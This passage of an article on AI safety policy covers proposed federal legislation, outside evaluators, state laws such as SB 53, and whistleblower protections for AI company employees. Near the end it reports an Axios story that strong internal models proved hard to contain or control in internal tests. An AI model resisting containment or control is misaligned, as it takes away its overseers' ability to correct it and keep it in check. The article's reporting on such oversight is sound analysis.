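OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives. According to Rubio-Licht, it would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process. In OpenAI's own pilot, the company decides how much access its assessors get, so how much a law would change depends on whether it defines that access.

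Elon Musk suggested that companies test one another's models before release. A rival would have a stronger incentive to find faults than an auditor who hopes to be hired again, but it would also have reasons to exaggerate them and to learn about its competitor's technology.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wanted measurement standards, a way to notify the relevant outsiders when a model fails a check, and a requirement to fix the failure. The state laws provide little of this. They punish a company for misleading people about a danger or for breaking its own framework, but a company with a permissive framework could report a serious danger accurately and release the model anyway.

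Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposes federal legislation that would go further. It would make risk assessments and outside testing compulsory, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei does not want a general pause.

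With the waiting period, outside scrutiny would start earlier, when a company begins to rely on a model internally. Current rules on public reports don't cover that stage. Testers would also have sixty days, or about 43 working days, which is roughly four times what METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. The worry is reasonable because Anthropic already employs staff to write risk reports and host evaluators, and a newcomer would have to hire similar staff before it could compete. Limiting the heaviest duties to the largest developers, as the state laws do, would reduce the problem. Even a rule that benefits Anthropic could make its safety claims easier to check.

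A federal law might replace the state ones. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Illinois has tried to protect its audits by accepting compliance with federal rules as a substitute only if those rules require independent audits at least equivalent to its own. That condition would not protect them if Congress overrode state law.

### Employees as a source of evidence

Employees can know that a company's published conclusions don't match its evidence before any auditor arrives. At Anthropic, at least 200 employees can read the unredacted risk report and compare it with the public one. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them, or use a contract to stop them, for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. They need reasonable cause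 to believe what they report, but not proof.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anyone who uses it gets monthly updates on the investigation, and directors and officers who aren't accused of wrongdoing see the reports every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that reporting probably contributed to it, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. The Illinois law gives similar protection against retaliation and requires the same kind of channel.

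California's lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protection, although contractors were the people using Anthropic's models while the filters were off. Engineers whose work has nothing to do with safety incidents have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The SB 53 protection covers only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and certain managers and colleagues, so it doesn't cover an employee who talks to METR or a journalist.

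Some employees talk to journalists. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped believing that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the report, those models were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff expected to solve the problem, some wanted training to stop, and others were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

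OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make the model safe.

The report is weaker evidence than a test result. "Many" could mean 20 people or 2,000, and employees who contact a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues. Outsiders also cannot see the tests that alarmed these employees. Still, they work at two competing companies, and they have less to gain from alarming the public than their employers have from reassuring it.

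They were also describing models on which the public has no right to a report. None of the three state laws requires a public report until a company deploys a model, and companies give state officials only confidential summaries of any assessments they make of its internal use.
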